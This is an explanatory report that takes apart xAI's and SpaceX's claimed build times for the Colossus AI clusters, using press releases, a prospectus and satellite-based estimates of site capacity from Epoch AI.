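# Interpreting claimed record build times for AI supercomputers

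## How a large AI cluster is built and what a build-time claim states

An AI supercomputer, or cluster, is a large set of specialized chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single job, such as training a language model. The chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), sit in cabinets called racks inside a data center, which powers and cools them. AI companies compete to own the largest clusters, and some also compete to build them fastest.

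The best-known build time comes from xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and merged into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. In September 2024, Musk announced that Colossus 1, xAI's first cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, was online with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, quotes the post: "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days." xAI went on to build Colossus 2 on sites in Memphis and just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX gives an even shorter time for the first part of Colossus 2.

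A build-time claim gives the number of days from a chosen start until a certain amount of capacity reached a certain state. A large project has many possible starts and finishes, so it helps to know what the work involves.

### The stages of construction

A project begins with a decision to build and the funding for it. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites through satellite images and permits, estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, quotes a similar split from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with about 70 percent going to processors and other IT equipment and 30 percent to the building, its mechanical and electrical systems and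 its grid connection. A company can fund the two parts at different times. At Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis expected the data center to be ready for its chips while xAI still had to raise the money to buy them, although Nvidia had already allocated them.

Next the company needs a site. Access to power is the most important factor. Distance from users matters little because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than a network takes to carry it. The site may be greenfield, meaning land with no usable building, or it may have a factory or warehouse that the company can retrofit. Either way, the company needs permits. SpaceX lists zoning, land-use and building-code permits, air-quality permits for permanent diesel generators and gas turbines, permits to discharge stormwater and wastewater, and fire-safety approvals.

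The power agreement is a contract with a utility for a stated number of megawatts by a stated date. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) describes the steps between the first request and the delivery of power: the utility studies the new load, plans transmission upgrades, buys equipment, builds lines and a substation, and obtains regulatory approval. The average wait in the United States is four years, according to a figure Lovely cites from the property firm JLL, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a 100 MW connection takes seven years on average. Companies that cannot wait generate electricity on site. For example, OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on its own gas generation and draw on the grid later.

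Equipment also takes a long time to arrive. Most manufacturers need two to four years to deliver a large power transformer, according to Lovely, and the project also needs switchgear, generators and cooling machines. The chips are a separate order, usually from a different supplier and on a different schedule.

Crews then put up the shell, which is the structure, walls and roof without any data-center equipment inside. This takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. During the fit-out that follows, electricians, pipefitters and network technicians install power distribution, cooling, racks and cabling. AI chips make this harder than in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of an Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common non-AI rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat.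 Liquid coolant has to flow through metal plates on the chips and pass its heat to a water circuit, and chillers or cooling towers outside release the heat into the air. All of that plumbing has to work before the chips can run at full power.

After connecting the racks, technicians commission the cluster by testing the power, cooling, servers and network until it can do sustained work. The network needs particular care because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly, and a congested link can delay the rest. NVIDIA (2024), which sold xAI the network equipment as well as the chips, reports that Colossus 1 sustained 95 percent data throughput, and puts standard Ethernet at that scale at 60 percent. Both figures come from the vendor, but they show how much the network can limit a cluster even when all its chips work.

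The first real job, often a training run, may start when only part of the cluster is ready. Full capacity can come much later, because the largest sites open in stages. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater data center would open its first phase in March 2026 and be fully operational by September 2027. Permanent power comes last, and until the grid connection or a permanent plant is ready, a site may run on mobile turbines, generators or batteries.

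### Why the longest chain sets the total

Many of these stages overlap. While crews build the shell, the utility can do its studies, factories can make the transformers and chips, and the finance department can still be raising money. On a site with several buildings, technicians can fit out one hall while other crews pour foundations for the next. Other steps have to wait for earlier ones. Racks cannot go into a hall until it has a roof, power and cooling, commissioning cannot start without racks, and a training run cannot start until the cluster has passed at least some of its tests.

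The total time therefore depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Suppose the shell takes 20 months to build, the transformers take 14 months to arrive, and the fit-out cannot begin without both. The fit-out then begins after 20 months, and getting the transformers earlier would not let it start sooner. Now suppose the company buys an empty factory instead. It avoids 20 months of building work, but the fit-out starts only six months sooner because it must still wait for the transformers.

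Power often takes the longest to secure. If the building shell takes two years and the grid connection takes four, the building can be finished but have no power. Lovely advises contractors to confirm a signed power commitment and a delivery date before continuing the design, and warns about contracts that define completion as a building that is ready rather than one that is energized and operating. On-site generation allows a cluster to run its first job without waiting for the grid, though the wait for a permanent grid supply continues.

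### Units of capacity

People describe the size of a cluster in four ways. The simplest is a chip count, which works well for comparing clusters that use the same chip. To compare clusters that use different chips, Epoch AI uses H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. A cluster of newer chips scores higher by this measure than its chip count. A real training run achieves only part of the peak performance.

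The two other measures are electrical. IT power is the capacity available to servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Engineers call the ratio of facility power to IT power Power Usage Effectiveness, and in Epoch AI's estimates it is typically about 1.3:

facility power ≈ 1.3 × IT power

A site with 100 MW of facility power can thus supply about 77 MW to its computers, and a site with 100 MW of IT power needs about 130 MW in all. Every per-megawatt figure therefore depends on which measure is used. For example, Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, for the same buildings and chips.

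### The headline figures

NVIDIA gives two times for Colossus 1: 122 days for the facility and the supercomputer together, and 19 days for the last phase of work inside the building. SpaceX repeats the 122 days, adds 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2, and compares both with an industry benchmark of about two years. A figure of 64 days for another cluster at Colossus 2 also circulates, but SpaceX does not include it in that comparison.

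| Figure | What it refers to | Start and end, as worded |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days | Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs | "From start to finish" |
| 19 days | Colossus 1 | First rack on the floor until training began |
| 91 days | Colossus 2, first cluster | Brought online; start not given |
| 64 days | Colossus 2, a second cluster | Not given in SpaceX's comparison |
| About two years | A 100 MW greenfield data center | Brought online; start not given |

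An earlier draft of SpaceX's prospectus described 91 days as an "eight-fold faster deployment timeline" than the two-year benchmark. Two years is about eight times 91 days, but whether the comparison is fair depends on what each figure measures.

### The parts of a claim

A complete build-time claim has this form:

*Capacity Q reached state E, N days after event S, starting from existing assets A and relying on temporary measures T.*

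N is the headline number, and its meaning depends on the other five parts. Q should have a unit and include only the capacity that had reached state E, which may be less than the company plans for the site. E is the end event. "Online" could mean that the chips have power, that a first job has started on some of them, or that all of them can work together for weeks. S is the start event, which could be anything from the board's decision to the arrival of the first rack. A covers what the builder did not have to wait for, such as a standing building, a grid connection or chips already in a warehouse, and T covers what the builder still had to replace afterwards.

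Published claims rarely specify all five. Musk's post of September 2024 gives Q as 100,000 H100s and N as 122, but describes S only as the "start" and E only as "online" and "finish". It omits A and T. SpaceX supplies part of A in its prospectus, where it states that it reused the shell of an existing factory.

### One project, several build times

A hypothetical project shows how much the details missing from a claim can matter. A company builds a data center with 100 MW of facility power on bare land. About 77 MW of that is IT power, enough for 600 racks if each needs 128 kW, including its share of the network and storage. With 72 chips per rack, the site will hold 43,200 chips. If each chip has 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100, that makes 108,000 H100-equivalents. The company has its permits when work on the land begins, and it rents gas turbines to supply power until the grid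 connection is ready.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −300 | The company applies for a grid connection and orders transformers |
| 0 | Crews start to clear the land |
| 430 | The transformers arrive |
| 610 | Crews finish the shell and the fit-out begins |
| 711 | The first rack rolls into the first hall |
| 730 | A training run starts on 150 racks, powered by the rented turbines |
| 850 | All 600 racks are working, still on turbines |
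| 1,160 | The utility delivers the full 100 MW and the turbines leave |

The company can truthfully call this a 19-day build because training began on 25 MW of hardware, a quarter of the planned capacity, 19 days after the first rack arrived. The hall already had power and cooling by then.

It can also call the project a four-month build, because the same 25 MW began training 120 days after the fit-out started. At that start, the shell was new and empty, and the transformers had already arrived.

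It is also a two-year build, because 730 days passed between the first work on the land and that training run. This count leaves out the 300 days in which the grid application and the transformer order were already under way. The project took 1,460 days, or four years, from the grid application to full capacity on permanent power.

The 19-day, four-month and two-year figures share the same end event, capacity and turbines. They differ only in the start event, and therefore in what already existed when the count began. A reader who compared the 19 days from one announcement with the two years from another would see an apparent 38-fold difference in speed, even though both figures describe the same project.

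Only 150 of the 600 racks were running after 19 days, and getting all 600 running took 139 days from the arrival of the first. The company therefore could not truthfully say that it had built a 100 MW cluster in 19 days.

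## The dates behind the 122, 19, 91 and 64 days

None of the headline figures comes with a start date. To find one, a reader has to decide which event marks the end, subtract the number of days from its date, and check what was happening at the site around then. Whether the first day is counted changes the start date by one day, which is too little to matter.

### When the 122 days ended

In his post on Labor Day, September 2, 2024, Musk wrote that xAI's team had brought Colossus 1 online "this weekend". The cluster therefore came online between Saturday, August 31 and Monday, September 2. Counting back 122 days puts the start between May 1 and May 3, 2024.

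Six weeks earlier, on July 22, Musk had posted a similar announcement, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Elon Musk fires up ‘the most powerful AI cluster in the world’* (2024). He congratulated xAI, X, Nvidia and other companies on "getting Memphis Supercluster training started at ~4:20am local time". He described the cluster as 100,000 liquid-cooled H100s on a single network. Some accounts end the 122 days at this first training run, which moves the start back to March 22.

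The 122 days more likely ended in September than in July. Musk gave no day count in July. He gave it in September, immediately after the sentence about the cluster coming online, and Business Insider also understood it as the time xAI needed to bring the cluster online. SpaceX has since applied the figure to the whole cluster, writing in the management discussion of its prospectus that it brought approximately 100,000 H100s online in 122 days. xAI probably had far fewer than that in July. Data Center Dynamics, in *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* (2024), cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 32,000 chips at the time, with the rest due by the fourth quarter.

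Training may not have begun on July 22. Data Center Dynamics thought that date unlikely because technicians need time to debug and optimize a cluster of that size before it can do useful work. It also warned against taking the stated hour literally, since Musk has long joked about the number 420. He may have been describing a short first job on part of the hardware, which would explain why he announced the cluster again in September.

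The July reading has some support in NVIDIA's press release of October 28, 2024, which gives the 122 days and the 19 days in consecutive sentences. The 19 days end when training began, so a reader could easily assume that the 122 days do too. NVIDIA does not say so, however, and the figures are equally consistent with training having begun partway through the 122 days.

Confusion about the finish also affected reports of xAI's schedule. Tom's Hardware had reported in May that Musk wanted to open the Memphis facility by fall 2025, so the July post made the project look a year early. Tom's Hardware suspected that the sources for the fall 2025 date were mistaken or had been misquoted. But Data Center Dynamics reported that Musk planned to add another 300,000 chips in the summer of 2025 and wanted the entire project running by that fall, so the original target may simply have applied to a much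 larger cluster than the one that started in 2024.

### Where the 122 days could have started

Neither Musk nor the companies that repeat his figure have said what happened at the beginning of May. The start could be the day a lease began, a contractor arrived or xAI's management gave the order.

*Colossus 1* (Epoch AI, 2026) dates the start of construction slightly earlier, to April 24, 2024, when crews added a road. From then to September 2 is 131 days, or 129 if the cluster came online on the Saturday. Musk's count is therefore seven to nine days shorter than the period of visible work, a difference of about 7 percent at most. The true difference could be larger. Epoch AI relies partly on satellite images, which show a site only on the days it is photographed, so crews may have been there before the road appeared.

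Epoch AI also gives September 2 as the date Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips. That is the date of Musk's post, so it is probably not an independent check on when the cluster came online. The April date is more useful because it does not depend on Musk's statements about the 122 days.

The date of the road also counts against the July reading. A 122-day count ending on July 22 would have begun 33 days before the road appeared. That is possible if xAI started counting when it chose the site in March 2024, but the count would then include time before construction started. The first visible work came only 89 days before July 22, so a company that wanted to advertise the speed of its construction crews could have claimed 89 days instead of 122.

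Hetzner, by contrast, writes that xAI selected Memphis only in June, and the headline of the same article says the cluster took "just three months". Three months fits a June start but not 122 days, which is four months, and it cannot be right if construction was under way in April. Data Center Dynamics reports that xAI announced its plans in June, so Hetzner may have mistaken the announcement for the decision.

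The March decision is the better starting point for measuring lead time, the time from committing to a project until it delivers usable capacity. Counting from March gives 155 to 185 days, or roughly five to six months, depending on the day of the decision. That is up to about 50% longer than Musk's figure. It still excludes any work xAI did to obtain chips before it had a site for them.

A property investor bought the empty factory in December 2023, between 246 and 276 days before the September announcement. Those eight or nine months should not count toward xAI's build time, because the investor bought the factory before xAI chose it, and a sale is not construction work. The purchase still matters because, by the time xAI went looking for a site, the investor already owned a large empty building and wanted a tenant.

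| Start event | Date | Days to the reported first training, July 22, 2024 | Days to the announcement, September 2, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investor buys the factory | December 2023 | 204 to 234 | 246 to 276 |
| xAI chooses the site | March 2024 | 113 to 143 | 155 to 185 |
| Crews add a road | April 24, 2024 | 89 | 131 |
| Unnamed event, inferred from Musk's count | May 3, 2024 | 80 | 122 |
| First rack arrives, inferred from NVIDIA's count | July 3, 2024 | 19 | 61 |

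For Colossus 1, the choice of start event changes the result by weeks rather than years. xAI took about half a year to announce a cluster of 100,000 chips, even counting from the month it chose the site.

### The 19 days from first rack to training

The 19 days, which run from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training, are the most clearly defined of the four figures. NVIDIA gives no dates, but if the training run is the one Musk announced on July 22, the first rack arrived on July 3.

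Other evidence fits an arrival in early July. On July 15, a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces was advertising for fiber technicians to work for xAI in Memphis, as one would expect if crews were still cabling the racks. Epoch AI estimates that about 25,000 chips were running by August 11. If the 19 days had instead ended with the launch at the beginning of September, the first rack would have arrived between August 12 and 14, after those chips were already running. If Data Center Dynamics was right that training started somewhat later than Musk said, the first rack could also have arrived somewhat later than July 3.

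These dates divide the 122 days into three periods. Counting from May 3, xAI spent 61 days getting the building ready before the first rack arrived, then 19 days getting to the start of training, and another 42 days before announcing that the whole cluster was online. This breakdown is reconstructed from three separate statements, none of which was precise about dates, but it shows that the 19 days can be part of the 122 days rather than a competing figure for the same work.

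The 19 days became famous through Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, who described them much more loosely in a podcast interview. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* quotes an abridged version of his remarks: "From the moment that we decided to go ... to training: 19 days." The decision to go ahead comes much earlier than the arrival of a rack. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang talks about Elon Musk building world's largest supercomputer* took him literally and included approving the concept, building the factory, shipping the hardware and tuning the software in the 19 days. Business Insider likewise reported that xAI had built a supercomputer in 19 days.

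That cannot be correct, because crews had been working at the site for at least 89 days by July 22, and xAI had chosen the site before that. HotHardware itself called the figure "a little misleading", noting that it covers only the time from hardware setup to the first use for training. Huang may have meant the decision to start installing, but the abridged version of the interview doesn't make this clear.

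He also said that a supercomputer of this kind would normally take three years to plan and, after the supplier delivered the equipment, another year to get working. The 19 days do not include xAI's planning, so they are not directly comparable with the full four years, which are 77 times as long.

Only the final year covers the same stage of work, which reduces the ratio to about 19. Even this ratio overstates xAI's advantage, because Huang's year ends when everything works, while the 19 days end when the first training begins. The closer match is the 61 days from the inferred arrival of the first rack to the announcement that the whole cluster was online, which reduces the ratio to about six.

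xAI took 155 to 185 days for the whole project, from choosing the site in March to the September announcement. Huang's four years are about eight to nine times as long. That is a large advantage, but the four-year figure is a rule of thumb from the head of the company that sold xAI its chips. Huang also credited part of the achievement to NVIDIA's infrastructure expertise, so he was partly praising his own company.

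### The doubling in 92 days

xAI also claims to have doubled Colossus 1, from 100,000 chips to 200,000, in 92 days. The natural start event would be the completion of the first half. Counting from September 2, 2024, the larger cluster would have been ready on December 3.

Epoch AI gives a much later date for 200,000 chips, February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after Musk's post. A 92-day count ending then would have to begin on November 17, 2024. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement 20 days earlier, in a press release of October 28, that xAI was already "in the process of doubling the size of Colossus".

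Epoch AI's date is not firm enough to refute the claim. Epoch AI chose it because Musk gave the new total around then, and because xAI reported that day that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. xAI could have finished installing the chips some time before either statement. If the 92 days began between September 2 and October 28, the doubling was complete between December 3 and January 28, which is 20 to 76 days before Epoch AI's date.

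xAI could also have started counting when the chips arrived. Musk wrote in September that the cluster would double "in a few months", and Hetzner reported that Musk still had to procure 50,000 of the newer H200 chips to do it. If the count began with their delivery, a 92-day installation could have ended in February even though preparations had started in October. There is no way to tell which possibility is right without a start date from xAI.

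The two counts should not be added to give 214 days for 200,000 chips, because that total is correct only if the doubling began on the day the first half came online and finished in early December. On Epoch AI's dates, the time from the first visible work to 200,000 chips was 299 days. SpaceX omits the 92-day figure from the prospectus passage that gives the other cluster times.

### The 91 days at Colossus 2

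SpaceX says the first cluster at Colossus 2, with about 110,000 GB200 processors, took 91 days, and the second, with 110,000 GB300 processors, took 64 days. The GB200 and GB300 are successive Nvidia designs, both newer than the H100. SpaceX doesn't define the start or end of these periods where it reports them, beyond using the word "online".

Satellite images give approximate dates. Epoch AI reports in *Colossus 2* (2026) that land clearing began next to an existing building on February 28, 2025. An image from September 8 shows a battery installation connected to the building and 121 chillers in place, which Epoch AI estimates could cool about 200 MW. The gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi were also in place but not fully connected. By October 19 the turbines looked connected, with little construction left around them.

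Epoch AI believes that the first cluster was running when the October image was taken. It bases this on the cluster size given in SpaceX's prospectus, the cooling equipment and earlier posts by Musk. If so, the cluster came online between the two images, 192 to 233 days after land clearing began.

The 91 days would therefore have started between June 9 and July 20, 2025. Crews had already been at the site for 101 to 142 days, so SpaceX left out a longer period of work than it counted. It may have counted from the start of the fit-out, the delivery of the first racks, or some other event.

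The end date is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI used SpaceX's own figures to identify the cluster, and an image cannot show whether the chips inside a building are running, so some of them might have been online before September 8. Even so, SpaceX almost certainly did not start its count when work on the land began, because 91 days after February 28 is May 30, more than three months before an image in which the turbines were still not fully connected.

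This affects the comparison with Colossus 1. SpaceX presents 91 days as an improvement on 122, but the two counts seem to begin at different stages. At Colossus 1 the implied start is seven to nine days after the first visible work, and at Colossus 2 it is more than three months after. With the first visible work as the start event for both sites, the order reverses:

| Site | First visible work | First cluster online | Days |
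|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 24, 2024 | By September 2, 2024 | 131 |
| Colossus 2 | February 28, 2025 | Between September 8 and October 19, 2025 | 192 to 233 |

On this basis, the first cluster at Colossus 2 took about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the one at Colossus 1. This does not necessarily mean that xAI built more slowly, because adding a road and clearing land are different kinds of work, and the Colossus 2 cluster had a larger electrical capacity. But it does mean that the fall from 122 to 91 days is poor evidence that xAI got faster.

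### The 64 days for the second cluster

SpaceX uses the 64 days to show that it can "rapidly scale our facilities once built", which suggests that at least part of the site was already standing when the count began. But according to Epoch AI's dates, the count could not have started when the first cluster came online.

Epoch AI still credits the site with only the first cluster in an image from January 13, 2026, and believes that the second was online by April 6. The gap between the two clusters is therefore at least 86 days (October 19 to January 13) and at most 210 days (September 8 to April 6). The minimum is 22 days longer than SpaceX's count of 64 days.

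If the 64 days ended between the January and April images, they began between November 10, 2025 and February 1, 2026. Work on the expansion probably began earlier. Between the October and January images, crews added more chillers, batteries and gas turbines, and an almost complete array of large fans that release heat into the air. Most of that array was already standing if the 64 days began close to February 1, but the count includes some of its construction if they began in November.

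| | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's count | 91 days | 64 days |
| Came online, from Epoch AI's images | September 8 to October 19, 2025 | January 13 to April 6, 2026 |
| Implied start of the count | June 9 to July 20, 2025 | November 10, 2025 to February 1, 2026 |
| Time since land clearing began | 192 to 233 days | 319 to 402 days |

By Epoch AI's dates, the second cluster came online at least 177 days, and possibly as many as 301, after the 91-day count began. The 91 and 64 days add up to only 155, so neither count includes the other 22 to 146 days. Counting from the first work on the land, the two clusters together took between ten and a half and a little over thirteen months.

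## How much capacity was running when the count stopped

The 122-, 91- and 64-day counts all end when a cluster is "online". How much computing capacity xAI had by then depends on what "online" means, and companies use the word differently. Epoch AI, which compares opening dates across sites, notes that some companies mark the day a site begins to draw operational power and others the day a cluster first comes online.

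### Five states of a cluster

A company could call a cluster online in any of five states, which can be weeks or months apart.

| State | What has happened | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered | The racks are in the building | Power, cooling and network links |
| Racks powered | The servers start up and pass basic checks | A network that can carry a large job |
| First job on some chips | Part of the cluster is training a model | The rest of the cluster |
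| One job across all chips | Every chip works on the same task at once | Evidence that the cluster can keep going |
| Sustained productive use | The cluster does useful work for weeks | Efficient use of each chip |

The difference between the third and fourth rows matters most for a training cluster. Four groups of 25,000 chips running separate jobs add up to 100,000 working chips, but each job uses only 25,000. Musk called Colossus 1 the most powerful AI training system in the world, which is a claim about what the chips can do together.

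Outsiders can rarely tell which state a cluster is in. Epoch AI dates a site's opening by looking for signs of electrical load, or for a finished building with cooling and power equipment. By default, it assumes a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete, and uses a later date if the cooling or power equipment is not there by then.

### Colossus 1 on day 122

Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of Colossus 1 at several dates:

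| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | Part of the first cluster is running |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | Musk announces that the cluster is online |
| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | The site has 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s |
| July 22, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | xAI adds 30,000 newer B200 chips |
| September 17, 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | xAI has removed some chillers and is adding cooling towers |
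| November 7, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | A third substation should be supplying the building |

If the first rack arrived on July 3, xAI started an average of about 640 chips a day to reach 25,000 by August 11. To reach 100,000, it would then have had to start about 3,400 a day for 22 days. This is possible if most of the racks were already in the building, waiting for electricity. But the September figure probably rests on Musk's post, so it is weak evidence that all 100,000 were running.

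Electricity was the main reason for doubt at the time. In July 2024, Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, tried to work out how many chips the site could power. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024) follows his reasoning. Patel first thought that the 7 MW coming from the grid could run only about 4,000 chips. He then noticed 14 mobile generators in satellite images, each able to supply 2.5 MW, and revised the grid supply to 8 MW:

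14 × 2.5 MW + 8 MW = 43 MW

That was enough for about 32,000 chips if xAI limited their power. Patel estimated that all 100,000 would need around 155 MW, or 1.55 kW per chip. A pending agreement could raise the grid supply to 50 MW in August, for a total of 85 MW with the same generators. At that rate, 85 MW would run about 55,000 chips. Tom's Hardware gave a figure of up to 64,000, which would require a power limit like the one in July. On these figures, xAI could not have run the whole cluster at full power on September 2 unless it had brought in more generators or a new 150 MW substation had opened months early.

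Musk's announcement did not settle how many chips were running. TechRadar's *xAI cluster is now the most powerful AI training system* (2024) repeated a warning that the 14 generators could not power 100,000 chips. Two people with direct knowledge of xAI's chip order and the site's power capacity told the technology publication The Information that they believed fewer than half of the chips were running, largely because of limited power or networking equipment.

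xAI did not publicly rebut these doubts with a count of working chips. Neither Musk nor the company responded to questions from Fortune (2024). In NVIDIA's press release of October 28, an xAI spokesperson called Colossus 1 the world's largest and most powerful supercomputer, without stating how many chips had worked on one job.

The best evidence for a date comes from the news site Semafor, which reported on September 27 that xAI had brought all 100,000 chips online at once earlier that week. Unnamed people with knowledge of the matter called this a new milestone, which implies that it had not happened by September 2, when Musk posted.

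Semafor's date is hard to reconcile with the grid supply. 3DTested, a hardware news site, treated a later approval for 150 MW of grid power as the step that would let all 100,000 chips run at the same time. With only 50 MW from the grid, xAI would have needed about 105 MW of its own generation, three times what Patel had counted in July. Semafor mentions gas turbines at the site but not their capacity. xAI may have installed enough turbines by late September, or it may have run all the chips below full power.

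If Semafor's sources were right, the full cluster took 143 to 147 days to build instead of 122, which is 17 to 20 percent longer but still under five months. The 122 days would then apply to a smaller cluster, possibly one with fewer than 50,000 working chips. Lengthening the build time and also reducing the chip count would correct for the same shortfall twice, because xAI spent the extra three weeks getting the remaining chips running.

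The larger cluster raises the same issue. In February 2025, xAI reported that it was running "jobs" on more than 150,000 chips, when the site had 200,000. The word "jobs" is plural, so it is unclear whether any single job used all of the chips that were running. Capacity could also fall after a cluster opened. Epoch AI lowered its capacity estimate by about a quarter in September 2025, when xAI was replacing the cooling equipment, and restored it in November.

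### How outsiders estimate capacity

Chips can't be seen from above, but the equipment that cools them is usually outside or on the roof. Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can sustain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate electrical capacity from a satellite image.

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are box-shaped units in neat rows, with many small fans on top. Cooling towers have fewer and much larger fans. The analyst then counts the units and, if each pixel in the image covers 30 centimeters or less, the fans on each unit.

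Next, the analyst estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating their capacity to the number of fans, the fans' diameter and the floor area of the unit. Two formulas convert the result into power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

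The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the plant must also remove. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE (Power Usage Effectiveness at full capacity) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about a site.

A Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good test. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat:

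144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent.

Where the number of chips is known, Epoch AI can skip the cooling model and multiply the number by the server power per chip. It then adds 14 percent for other IT equipment. Epoch AI considers this method more trustworthy, but it seldom has the data. For the first cluster at Colossus 2, Epoch AI quotes SpaceX's prospectus as giving 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers:

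210 MW × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW of IT power

The 121 chillers at the site in September 2025 could support about 200 MW, at 1.65 MW each. This total is 16 percent below the chip-based figure, and xAI may have added more chillers before the cluster was fully running.

One GB200 module contains two B200 GPUs, so SpaceX's "110,000 GB200 processors" could mean 110,000 GPUs or 220,000. The power figure makes 110,000 much more likely. At that count the servers use 1.9 kW per GPU, whereas 220,000 GPUs would put them under 1 kW per GPU, below the roughly 1.2 kW implied by Epoch AI's figures for the older H100s at Colossus 1.

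The same cooling equipment removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it, and product specifications allow for a true capacity between half and twice the estimate from Epoch AI's model. Errors have been smaller in practice. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Its estimates differed from less certain reference values, such as chip counts, by a factor of 1.5 or less in an earlier version of its error analysis, and are between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values in the current version. However, Epoch AI tuned the model using some of this reference data, so the model may be less accurate at an unfamiliar site. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

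Larger errors happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, and later learned that what it had taken for cooling towers were air-cooled condensers. Some Amazon data centers have no obvious external cooling, so the model does not cover them.

Colossus 1 is a difficult case because it used both chillers and cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the site range from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Estimates with that range can distinguish a 300 MW site from a gigawatt site, but they could not confirm that xAI had 100,000 chips running instead of 70,000.

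Other documents help to narrow the range. Air-quality permits list the capacity of backup generators, and utilities sometimes disclose how much power a customer has requested. Epoch AI has six estimates, from different sources, of the facility power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Images can also help check a company's announcements. The Federation of American Scientists compares photographs of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its builder, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows a building with unfinished foundations. Khazna may have been referring to some other part of the work. The word "online" is ambiguous in the same way in Memphis.

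### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was "now operational" and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site was running but would probably not reach 1 GW until May. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reports that Epoch AI saw about 350 MW of cooling capacity. That was too little to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter, when cold air helps with cooling.

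The prospectus that SpaceX published later that year allows a second test using the company's own numbers. It lists the first two clusters at 210 and 220 MW, and a following phase at more than 400 MW. Epoch AI matched each to a satellite image, which it used to establish the date and to check whether the site had enough cooling and generation. Its figures for IT power equal SpaceX's totals plus 14 percent.

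| Date of image | SpaceX's compute power, running total | IT power | Facility power, at 1.3 to 1.4 times IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 311 to 335 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 311 to 335 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 637 to 686 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,230 to 1,324 MW |

Four days before Musk's post, the site therefore had about a quarter of a gigawatt of IT power and roughly 110,000 of the 550,000 chips. The 350 MW of cooling was more than this cluster needed, probably because xAI was already installing equipment for the next one.

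Musk did not specify a measure, and some favor his claim more than others. Facility power is a reasonable choice, and Epoch AI uses it to decide when a site has reached a gigawatt. By that measure, Colossus 2 was at about a third of a gigawatt. The second cluster might have started between the January 13 image and the January 17 post, since Epoch AI knows only that it was running by April 6. Including it would bring the total to at most 686 MW.

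A large error in the cooling estimate would not be enough either. If the true cooling capacity was 700 MW, twice Epoch AI's estimate, and all of it served IT equipment, facility power could have been 980 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. That is still just short, even with the most favorable value at every step, and SpaceX's figures for the clusters suggest a much lower number.

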